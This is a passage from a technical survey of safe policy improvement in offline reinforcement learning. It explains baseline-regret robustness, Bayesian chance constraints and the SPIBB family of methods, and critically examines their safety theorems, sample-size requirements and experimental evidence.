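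In sequential problems, changing one action also changes which states come later. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore estimates how much the new policy's state-visitation frequencies differ from a reference policy's, instead of estimating each policy's value separately.

### The largest gain that holds in every model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make the comparison inside each model of an ambiguity set 𝒫, a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. They look for the policy that solves

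max over π of min over M in 𝒫 of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. Whenever the true model is in the set, this policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The ordinary robust approach requires the new policy's value in its own worst model to exceed the baseline's value in its own best model. These can be two different models, although only one can be true. Petrik and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong, retold here with a shop that first chooses a supplier and then sells its goods in an uncertain market. The new policy's supplier is known to save 1, and both policies then do the same thing in the market, which yields −10 in one model and +10 in the other.

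The baseline is therefore worth −10 or +10, and the new policy −9 or +11. The ordinary test compares the new policy's lowest value, −9, with the baseline's highest, +10, and rejects the new policy even though it is better by 1 in every model. The baseline would also fail this test against itself, because −10 is less than +10.

Ordinary robust optimization can also choose the wrong policy. Suppose the shop could avoid the market by selling everything to a wholesaler at a guaranteed loss of 5. Combined with the cheaper supplier, this plan loses only 4 in both models, so it has the best worst case. But it is 14 worse than the baseline if the market is good. Maximizing the smallest gain over the baseline keeps the shop in the market and changes only the supplier. *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) describes a similar case in control engineering. The ordinary robust method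 chooses a controller that barely reacts, while the baseline-relative method keeps the existing controller because no other is sure to improve on it.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives a simple solution for single decisions when the recorded decisions may have depended on unrecorded causes, such as a patient's appearance. Even unlimited data then give only an interval for a treatment's effect on each kind of patient. The best rule keeps the baseline's decision if the interval contains zero and otherwise follows the sign of the effect. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also uses the worst-case comparison with a baseline as an objective for such data.

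### Randomized policies and computational hardness

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always among the best. This is no longer true when the aim is the largest guaranteed gain. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, there are two possible models:

| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
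| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Policy A helps only in model 1 and policy B only in model 2, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them at random gains 0.5 on average in each model. A search limited to deterministic policies would find no guaranteed improvement here.

The problem is also NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and the task is only to find the model in which its gain over the baseline is smallest. In the ordinary robust problem with a rectangular set, one can find the worst transition probabilities for each state separately, using a single value per state. Here the worst model has to be both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. When both policies take the same action in a state, the same probabilities affect both, and the most harmful choice depends on what each policy does afterwards and how often it reaches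 that state. Petrik and colleagues prove hardness by encoding logical formulas in the transitions, so that computing the smallest gain would determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

### An approximation and its problems

The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same value in every model, so maximizing the smallest gain is the same as maximizing the worst-case value, which the robust recursion can do. The approximate algorithm assumes this by setting the allowed error to zero for every action the baseline takes. It keeps the allowed error for all other actions and solves the resulting robust problem. In the shop example, it finds the better policy.

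Petrik and colleagues offer two justifications. The data often come from the baseline, so its actions have the most observations, and errors in the transitions often affect both policies in similar ways. For the other actions, the allowed error, measured as the sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, is

√( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln(S A 2^S / δ) )

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 50 states, 5 actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations, this is 0.93, when the largest possible error is 2. The algorithm will therefore depart from the baseline only where there are plenty of data or the gain is large.

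The experiments tested the algorithm on a simulated website with 36 customer states and on a battery that buys and sells electricity at varying prices. With few samples on the website, the algorithm did significantly better than ordinary robust optimization with a safety test, while optimizing the estimated model directly could be much worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, the algorithm did best in most cases. These results are averages over 40 runs for the website and 5 for the battery, so they are weak evidence of how often the algorithm returns a bad policy. The website data also came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the first justification did not apply to that test.

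Laroche and colleagues left this algorithm out of their experiments for three reasons. First, it assumes no error in the baseline's transitions. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the allowed error is zero everywhere, and the algorithm reduces to finding the best policy in the estimated model, with no protection. Second, it takes so much computation that measuring its failure rate is barely practical except on simple problems. Third, it needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and this test always failed in their experiments.

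The first objection is the most serious. Suppose the baseline's action in some state is worth 10, but a few unlucky observations give an estimate of 6, while another action is certain to be worth at least 7. The algorithm treats the 6 as exact and switches, which can lose 3. Petrik and colleagues define the problem for deterministic baselines, so their algorithm does not have to handle a baseline that takes every action. But if a deterministic baseline generated all the data, the data contain no observations of other actions and give little or no basis for improvement. The approximation is most useful when the baseline is deterministic and some of the data come from other policies. Laroche and colleagues' own method avoids the hard optimization by using observation counts to decide where the policy may change.

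### Limiting the posterior probability of harm

To check the Bayesian version of the safety condition, the analyst evaluates both policies in each posterior draw and counts the draws in which the new one is good enough. This check is easy, but finding the best policy that passes it is intractable in general.

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, study single decisions and limit a different risk, the share of the population in groups whose expected outcome is worse than under the existing policy. If a policy raises the outcome by 4 for half the population and lowers it by 2 for the other half, the average rises by 1, but half the population is worse off. Because this share is uncertain, they average it over the posterior and require the average to be at most ε. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they choose the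 one with the highest posterior expected value.

A constraint on a probability usually makes optimization difficult, because the probability can change in complicated ways with the policy. Here one can calculate each group's contribution in advance:

1. For each group and each possible decision, use posterior draws to compute the expected gain over the existing decision.
2. Compute the share of draws in which that gain is negative. This is the decision's risk for that group, and keeping the existing decision has a risk of zero.
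3. Choose decisions that maximize the average gain across the population while keeping the average risk at or below ε.

The constraint is linear because the expected share of people in harmed groups is the average of the groups' probabilities of harm, whether or not harm to different groups tends to occur together.

In an example from Jia and colleagues, the existing policy treats nobody, and there are two groups. The treatment effect in the first group has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so the probability of harm is 16%. In the second, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the probability of harm is below 0.1%. If the groups are equally large, treating both has an average risk of 8%. The method treats both groups when ε = 0.1, but when ε = 0.05 it treats only the second and gives up the larger but less certain gain from the first.

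The limit does not distinguish between a policy that is sure to harm 5% of the population and one that has a 5% chance of harming everyone. It also does not account for the size of the harm or limit the probability that the new policy's average value is below the baseline's. Safe policy improvement in the usual sense would need a separate constraint on that probability.

The constraint can nevertheless improve the average outcome. In simulations with 50 to 500 observations, a limit of about 0.05 gave policies with a higher average value than no limit, especially when data were scarce or noisy. The limit stopped the method from making changes on weak evidence.

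### Security scores in the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to rate the security of regions in South Vietnam. The system turned 169 indicators into 20 scores on military, political, social and economic conditions. Fixed tables then combined these in three stages into a single security score from 1 to 5. Commanders used this score when choosing targets for air strikes, giving higher priority to regions with low scores. Dell and Querubin had earlier compared regions just above and below the score thresholds and found that the strikes increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement.

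The data covered 1,954 regions in the last quarter of 1969, of which the air force targeted 1,024. Regional safety, the economy and civic society in January 1970 were analysed as separate outcomes. The aim was to find new tables that would have led to better outcomes, while limiting the risk of leaving regions worse off than under the original system. In the new tables, as in the originals, a higher score on any input could never lower the security score.

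The system was deterministic, so regions with identical inputs always got the same score, and the records contain no outcomes for those inputs under a different score. Importance weights cannot estimate these missing outcomes. The Bayesian model instead extrapolates from regions with similar inputs, using a prior on how smoothly the effects of the score vary.

Jia and colleagues first replaced only the final table, which combines the military, political and socioeconomic scores. With ε = 0.1, the new table generally rated regions as more secure than the original, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. It also gave less weight to military factors and more to socioeconomic ones. Raising ε allowed more table entries to change and increased the expected benefit. When they let the tables at all three stages change, socioeconomic scores again became more important for all three outcomes.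 Enemy military activity and presence became much less important when the outcome was the economy or civic society.

The direction of these changes agrees with Dell and Querubin's finding that the strikes were counterproductive, and it changed little under different priors. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because nobody could test the new tables and every estimate relies on extrapolation. In simulations with a deterministic baseline, a prior that assumed smoother effects led to more extrapolation and put more groups at risk. The analysis also assumes that a region's score affected only that region, which is doubtful because fighters and refugees could move between regions.

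## Keeping the baseline policy where data are scarce

Where an action has too few observations, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) makes the new policy take it exactly as often as the baseline does. This avoids the hard search for a policy that beats the baseline in every plausible model.

Copying the baseline policy where data are scarce works because errors shared by both policies' estimates tend to cancel when the policies are compared. If both policies take a rarely tried action equally often, an error in that action's estimated value shifts both estimates in the same direction. Shared errors also tend to cancel when an analyst evaluates two policies on the same visitors.

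### The algorithm

The method, which Laroche and colleagues proposed, needs the batch data, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧. It works as follows:

1. Estimate a model M̂ from the data, and count the observations N(s, a) of every state-action pair.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ observations as rare.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute the value in M̂ of taking each action in each state and following the current policy afterwards.
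4. In each state, give the rare actions their baseline probabilities. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Without the constraint on rare actions, steps 3 to 5 are policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy in a known model. Laroche and colleagues prove that the constrained version converges to the best policy in M̂ among those that keep the baseline's probabilities for all rare pairs. It takes little more computing time than the standard version and uses the whole record, with no held-out test set.

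Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and N∧ is 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Observations | Estimated value | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

Action 2 has only 3 observations, so it keeps its probability of 0.3, although its estimated value is the lowest. The remaining 0.7 can go to actions 1 and 3, and the algorithm gives all of it to action 3. The estimated value of the state rises from 0.35 to 0.45. These action values assume that later decisions follow the current policy. They can change as the policy changes in other states, so the algorithm repeats the calculation.

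If only one action in a state has enough observations, SPIBB changes nothing there, because that action can only receive the probability it already had. For the same reason, SPIBB returns a deterministic baseline unchanged if that baseline generated all the data.

### Dropping rare actions

Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In the example, it drops action 2 and always takes action 3, which raises the estimated value to 0.6.

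The two versions treat rare actions with high estimates the same way. In an example from the paper, four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and last are rare. Both versions keep the last action's probability at 0.2 rather than raising it, since its high estimate may be luck. SPIBB also keeps the first at 0.1 and gives the third 0.7, while the variant lowers the first to 0 and gives the third 0.8.

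The variant has no safety guarantee, because it drops actions based on estimates that may be badly wrong. Suppose action 2 in the table is really worth 1, and its three observed returns happened to be low. The variant's policy is then worth 0.60 in that state, less than the baseline's 0.62, while SPIBB's policy is worth 0.72.

### The safety theorem

Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let V_max be an upper limit on the size of any policy's value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of SPIBB's policy is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

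ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln(2SA·2^S / δ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

The square root, ε, limits the error in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair that is not rare, the estimated next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε in total. The logarithm contains SA because the bound must hold for all pairs at once, and 2^S because it must hold for every group of next states. The factor V_max/(1 − γ) converts an error in the probabilities into an error in value. An error can recur at every step, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps, which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

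The part in square brackets is the improvement that M̂ predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB can choose. If the error term is 0.05 and the predicted improvement is 0.08, ζ is −0.03, so the theorem guarantees a real improvement of at least 0.03.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, describe the choice of N∧ as a trade-off, because raising this threshold shrinks the error term but leaves less room for improvement. They also note that the error in an earlier bound for ordinary optimization in M̂ depends on the least-observed pair in the record, which almost always has no observations, even in very small tasks. SPIBB's theorem replaces this smallest count with N∧, so gaps in the record no longer make the bound useless.

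For a fixed V_max, the error term grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), whereas the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the horizon. Holding V_max fixed somewhat favors SPIBB in this comparison, because V_max also grows with the horizon if the system earns a reward at every step. The error term then grows with the square of the horizon, and the number of observations needed to offset that growth increases with the fourth power of the horizon.

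### Why the theorem holds

The proof must account for the rare actions, whose effects may be badly wrong in M̂. Laroche and colleagues do so by treating everything between one free choice and the next as a single long step. After a well-observed action, the policy may take one or more rare actions, each with the baseline's probability, before it reaches a state where it can again choose freely. Every policy that SPIBB considers acts in the same way during such a stretch. Each recorded use of the well-observed action is therefore an example of where the long step leads, and the data contain at least N∧ such examples.

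The errors in these long steps are therefore at most ε, so the value of any policy SPIBB allows differs between M̂ and the true model by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). In the worst case, M̂ overestimates the new policy by this amount and underestimates the baseline by the same amount, which gives the factor 4 in the theorem. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the error for each policy is at most half this bound but have not proved it.

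The argument requires that the baseline generated the data. Otherwise, the recorded stretches would reflect how often another policy takes the rare actions. In the worked state, a baseline that takes action 2 with probability 0.3 would normally take it about 20 times in 68 visits, but the data contain only 3 observations of it. Part of that record presumably came from a different policy, in which case the theorem would not cover it.

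### How many observations the guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues also give a count condition, which they take from earlier work by Petrik and colleagues. If every state-action pair has at least

N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA·2^S / δ)

observations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in M̂ is within ζ of the best possible value, and ordinary optimization is safe. Take a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, and ask for ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is then 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each of the 100 pairs needs about 8.2 million observations.

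SPIBB does not require every pair to reach the threshold, but its theorem requires more observations of those that do. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rearrange the theorem, leaving out the predicted improvement, and get a constant of 32 instead of 8. With that constant, each pair where the policy may change needs about 33 million observations. Their tighter bounds still require more than 10 million per pair in a problem with 100 states.

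The experiments use thresholds N∧ of about 5 to 20. With N∧ = 10 in the 25-state problem, the theorem's error term is about 181. No policy can be worth more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these thresholds. The error term falls below 1 only when N∧ exceeds about 328,000.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) came to the same conclusion in an independent comparison, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. They used a problem with 25 states and 5 actions to test the guarantees of several methods. They calculated that SPIBB needed a threshold of 1,832,114 for a bound that would allow a loss of 8 from a baseline worth about 30. (The formula gives about 2.07 million at δ = 0.05, and their figure seems to use δ = 0.95.) They left SPIBB out of that test because it would have returned the baseline unless the record had far more than 10 million observations. In their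 performance tests, the best thresholds were 7 and 10.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes how users often set N∧ and δ themselves and then compute the resulting ζ. This reverses the original problem, in which the organisation decides how large a loss ζ it can accept.

Small thresholds can still prevent the worst mistakes. Suppose an action moves a robot in the intended direction 75% of the time. A single observation has a 25% chance of showing a wrong move, in which case M̂ gives that move a probability of 1. With 10 observations, the chance that fewer than half show the intended direction is only 2%. Ten observations are far too few for a precise estimate, but they usually show roughly what an action does.

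Counts can also overstate the evidence when observations are not independent. The catalogue firm's record had about 160 million observations for 500 groups of customers. Even a group that the firm mailed 93% of the time probably had thousands of cases of not mailing, far above a threshold of 10. But for the most valuable customers, nearly all such cases came from nine mailing dates. With that threshold, SPIBB would have allowed a policy that stopped mailing the firm's best customers, the kind of change that lost money in the field test.

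### The gridworld experiments

Laroche and colleagues first ran experiments on a 5×5 grid in which an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.1, and backwards with probability 0.05. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy has a value of 0.6, roughly the values of reaching the goal in 18 steps and in 10.

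They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, used every method to compute a policy from each dataset, and calculated each policy's true value. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported both the mean value and the mean over the worst 1% of runs. The second mean matters more for safety, because a method with a good average can still sometimes return a terrible policy.

Basic RL, which optimizes in M̂, improved on the baseline on average but performed well below the best policy. More data did not always help, and Basic RL's worst runs were sometimes very bad even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain them only once or twice in a given state. If one of those attempts happens to turn out well, Basic RL bases its policy on it.

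SPIBB came close to the best average results, and its worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories. The relaxed variant did slightly better on both measures, and its worst runs were above the baseline throughout. With N∧ = 20, both versions were more cautious but still almost reached the best policy on large datasets. Wienhöft and colleagues later repeated the gridworld test with 1,000 runs per dataset size and added two other problems. On all three problems, Basic RL's worst runs fell well below the baseline at several dataset sizes.

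The variant succeeds because this baseline tends to prefer good actions, so the actions it rarely takes are usually bad, and dropping them usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a policy that chose actions at random, an action's rarity was no longer related to its quality, and standard SPIBB did slightly better than the variant. The theorem does not cover this test, because the baseline had not generated the data. In this test, both versions were sometimes unsafe with thresholds up to 10 and at most 20 trajectories, while Basic RL became safe at 100 trajectories.

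### How the competing methods were set up

Laroche and colleagues chose the settings of the competing methods by performance, which in several cases removed their guarantees. For High Confidence Policy Improvement, they used a t-test and found that δ = 0.9 gave the best compromise between average and worst-case results. At that setting, the lower bound has only 10% confidence, and the t-test formula places it about 1.28 standard errors above the estimated value, so greater uncertainty raises the bound instead of lowering it. Their version also mixed the candidate with the baseline in 11 different proportions and returned the mixture with the highest bound on the test data, whereas the original algorithm tests only one candidate.

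The robust method maximizes the worst-case value over an ambiguity set. Its safety test failed on every dataset in the benchmark, so with the test it would always have returned the baseline. Laroche and colleagues therefore reported its results without the test, and it performed worse than Basic RL. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never directed it toward the goal.

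Another competitor, the reward-adjusted method, subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from the estimated reward of each action. In theory, κ should be about 100 in this problem, but the experiments used 0.003 and again left out a safety test that always failed. With κ at 0.003, the method's average result was as good as the relaxed variant's, though it had some disastrous runs on small datasets. It behaved like Basic RL at 0.002 and avoided the goal at 0.004.

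So the experiments compare how well tuned methods perform, and provide little evidence about their guarantees. This includes SPIBB, whose thresholds were far lower than its theorem requires. But SPIBB worked over a wide range of thresholds, while the reward-adjusted method needed an almost exact value of κ. This is a practical advantage because an organisation with only batch data can't try different settings in the true environment, as the researchers did.

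### Weak and strong baselines

To see when SPIBB helps, Laroche and colleagues generated random models with 50 states and 4 actions, each leading to four possible next states. (The paper's appendix gives 25 states.) They varied the baseline's quality with a number η. At η = 0.1, the baseline's value is 10% of the way from a random policy's value to the best possible value, and at η = 0.9 it is 90% of the way.

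With the weak baseline, SPIBB had a worse average and was less safe than basic RL and the reward-adjusted method, and it caught up only on larger datasets. When the baseline is poor, almost any change based on data is an improvement, and copying the baseline mostly preserves its mistakes. If a weak baseline takes the best action in some state only 5% of the time, the dataset needs about 200 visits to that state to include 10 observations of that action. Until then, SPIBB's new policy also takes the action only 5% of the time.

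With the strong baseline, the average results were close, and the relaxed variant was slightly ahead. In the worst 1% of runs, Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB versions safe, allowing for small losses. On their scale, where 0 is the baseline and 1 the best policy, they still consider −0.5 good. This is reasonable at η = 0.9, where −0.5 means a policy 85% of the way from random to optimal instead of 90%. They add that the theorem predicts such losses, but with N∧ = 10 it would also allow losses far larger than any policy could cause.

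The way the baselines were built probably favoured SPIBB. Each was based on the true values of the actions, with better actions made more likely, and random errors were then added until it had the intended quality. The actions that the stronger baselines avoided were therefore usually worse ones, which may not be true of the actions that a hospital's or a company's current policy avoids.

In one test by Scholl and colleagues, a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. They made the baseline more realistic by designing it from a rough understanding of the river, without using the best policy. In 10,000 runs, methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had the best average results, and methods that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, had the best results in the worst 1% of runs. But the two original SPIBB versions were the weakest of the restricting methods.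 The others allow small changes in how often the policy takes uncertain actions, instead of applying a fixed cut-off.

Falling back on the baseline policy also preserves any harm that policy does. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe. If a hospital's current policy is dangerous for patients with a rare condition, the recorded data probably include few such patients, and the policy learned with SPIBB will keep treating them the same way.

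### A neural-network version for helicopter navigation

In larger problems, the same state rarely occurs twice, so almost every count is 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues therefore replaced counts with pseudo-counts, which also include observations of the same action in similar states. An observation at distance d from the current state adds 1 − d to the pseudo-count, or nothing if d is greater than 1. They combined pseudo-counts with DQN, a method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action.

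Ordinary DQN uses the highest predicted action value as the value of the next state. SPIBB-DQN weights the values of rare actions by their baseline probabilities and gives the remaining weight to the highest value among the other actions. In the example state, ordinary DQN would use 0.6, and SPIBB-DQN would use 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. If the network wrongly predicted a value of 2 for the rare action, ordinary DQN would use 2 and SPIBB-DQN would use 1.02. The error would still affect SPIBB-DQN's estimate, but it could not make the new policy take the rare action more often.

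The test task was to land a simulated helicopter near a target. The state is the helicopter's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the nine actions apply different combinations of thrust. A landing earns up to 10 points depending on its distance from the target, while a bad landing or flying too fast loses 1 point. The baseline was a partly trained network that chose its actions with some randomness.

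With datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted method stayed far below the baseline at every setting tried. When Laroche and colleagues reduced the random noise in the helicopter's movements, the baseline improved and became harder to beat. With more noise, SPIBB-DQN still improved on it.

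Each result comes from 300 runs, but these used only 20 datasets, with 15 training runs on each. The worst 10% may therefore reflect just a few unlucky datasets. The safety theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes a finite number of states and real counts. The pseudo-counts depend on a measure of distance that suits this task, where nearby positions and similar speeds call for similar actions. For patient records or web pages, someone would first have to decide which states are similar, and a poor choice could make an almost untried action look well tested.

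## Extensions and corrections of baseline bootstrapping

With a count threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for an action with 9 observations but places no limit on changes to the probability of one with 11. It also needs the baseline's action probabilities, and its theorem is useful only with millions of observations per state-action pair. Later methods try to remove these limitations, but several of their guarantees have gaps.

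### A budget instead of a threshold

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and e(s, a) is a bound on the estimation error for that action, which shrinks as 1/√N(s, a). SPIBB is the special case in which rare actions have infinite error and the budget never runs out for the others.

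In the state from the earlier example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their estimated values are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and the record has 40, 3 and 25 observations of them. Up to a constant factor, their errors are 0.16, 0.58 and 0.20. Moving probability from action 2 to action 3 uses 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78 of the error budget per unit moved, so a budget of 0.1 allows a move of 0.13. Action 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.17, and action 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.33. SPIBB would have left action 2 at 0.3 and moved all of action 1's probability to action 3.

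Soft-SPIBB moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the largest gain per unit of error, until it has used up the error budget. It then re-estimates the action values and starts again from the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues found that it did better than SPIBB in random models with a strong baseline, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

They give two safety theorems. The first covers any policy whose actions in every state are at least as good on average as the baseline's, when their values are estimated as if the baseline made all later decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy performs worse than the baseline by at most εV_max/(1 − γ). A single round of the algorithm produces such a policy, but later rounds may not. The second theorem covers the full algorithm, but assumes that after any action, the average error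 for the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the current error.

### The gap in the proof and a corrected version

Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails even in very simple models. Suppose the data contain 100 observations of an action that leads to four states, 25 times each, and nothing else leads to those states. The error is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 for the first action and to 1/√25 = 0.2 for what follows. It therefore doubles, but the assumption allows it to grow by only about 5% when the discount factor γ is 0.95. With n equally likely next states, the average error grows by a factor of at least √n, whatever the dataset, so two next states are enough to violate the assumption when γ is above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random models that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found no case that satisfied the assumption with γ above 0.6.

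This leaves the full Soft-SPIBB algorithm without a valid proof, though it doesn't show that the algorithm is unsafe. The corrected version, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, applies the first theorem's condition in every round. Scholl and colleagues also had to repair that theorem. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from the model M̂, but the inequality is for averages of independent values, and these action values are not such averages. They instead average the recorded returns that followed each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max bounds the size of a single return.

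They tested the guarantee on the problem of the boat near a waterfall, with ε = 0.01, G_max = 40 and γ = 0.95. These values allow a loss of at most 8 from the baseline's value of 29.5. The best possible policy is worth 43.1. In the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, the new policies averaged 29.6 with 5,000 recorded steps and 32.1 with a million. An error bound that also uses the variance of the returns raised the average with a million steps to 35.4.

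The method never broke its guarantee in these runs, but the theorem requires independent returns, and the data came from one long trajectory, in which returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards. Scholl and colleagues also compared the methods' performance at δ = 1, which gives no confidence. In that comparison, the corrected algorithm performed slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB. The best version in the family has no proof and counts only increases in an uncertain action's probability against the budget.

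### Estimating an unknown baseline

When the data don't include the baseline's action probabilities, Simão and colleagues estimate them and run SPIBB with the estimates. They estimate the probability of an action in a state as the fraction of recorded visits to that state in which the action was taken. If a state has no recorded visits, they give all actions equal probability.

The guarantee still compares the new policy with the true baseline, but both of its terms get worse. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, and the slack ζ grows by

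(2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward and n is the number of trajectories. Long trajectories don't help here, because the states that one trajectory visits depend on each other. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the added slack is about 5 for 10,000 trajectories. In the grid problem, no policy is worth more than 1. Bringing the added slack down to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories, and raising the count threshold does not reduce it.

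Part of the proof is also informal. It treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the data, because the data are at least as probable under the estimate as under the true baseline. But SPIBB's theorem applies to a policy fixed before the data are collected, and the estimate depends on the data.

In practice, the cost is much smaller than the bound suggests. In random models, the estimated baseline even led to slightly better average results than the true one, though the worst runs were worse with very small datasets. The cost was clearer in the helicopter task, where a neural network had to learn the baseline from the recorded actions. These results come from 1,000 datasets of each size, and the true baseline is worth 2.27:

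| Method | Recorded steps | Average value, known baseline | Average value, estimated baseline | Share better than true baseline, known | Share better than true baseline, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 3,000 | 2.85 | 2.29 | 93% | 58% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 3,000 | 2.99 | 2.48 | 99% | 76% |
| SPIBB | 10,000 | 3.34 | 2.97 | 99% | 97% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 10,000 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 100% | 99.6% |

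With 3,000 steps, the estimated baseline had a value of only 1.47, so in many runs SPIBB first had to make up for errors in the estimate.

### Two successors for every action

The 2^S in SPIBB's theorem makes the required number of observations grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two outcomes each.

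Suppose an action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the restructured model, it leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an auxiliary state, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 and to state 3 with probability 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. The probability of reaching state 3 is still 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5. The auxiliary state has a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The data split in the same way. With 3, 2 and 5 recorded transitions to the three states, the first step went to state 1 in 3 of 10 cases, and the second went to state 2 in 2 of the remaining 7.

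An action with k possible next states needs k − 2 auxiliary states. The restructured model has more probabilities to estimate, but each step has only two outcomes. This replaces ln(2SA·2^S/δ) with ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows only logarithmically with S. The construction is used only in the proof, so SPIBB still runs on the original data, and the user sets a lower threshold for the same guarantee.

A second version replaces the general inequality with quantiles of a beta distribution, the posterior for a single unknown probability under a uniform prior. This is tighter, but it brings a Bayesian assumption into the guarantee. For 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds, in millions of observations per state-action pair:

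| States | Original SPIBB | Two successors | Two successors with beta quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |

The paper reports that the two-successor bound is 10 times smaller than the original for around 100 states, but its formulas give a factor of about 5. The thresholds remain impractical because the construction reduces only the logarithm, and the factor multiplying it, 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), is still 1.28 million.

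Wienhöft and colleagues therefore tested the idea indirectly. They ran SPIBB with one of the usual small thresholds, computed the resulting ζ, and ran it again with the lower thresholds that their formulas give for the same ζ. In the 25-state grid, this lowered a threshold of 20 to about 11. With the beta version, policies began to improve with about half as much data. But at such thresholds, ζ is far larger than any loss a policy could cause. The experiment shows that lower thresholds can work well, but a user could have found this by lowering the threshold without the new theory.

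### Sharing observations between states

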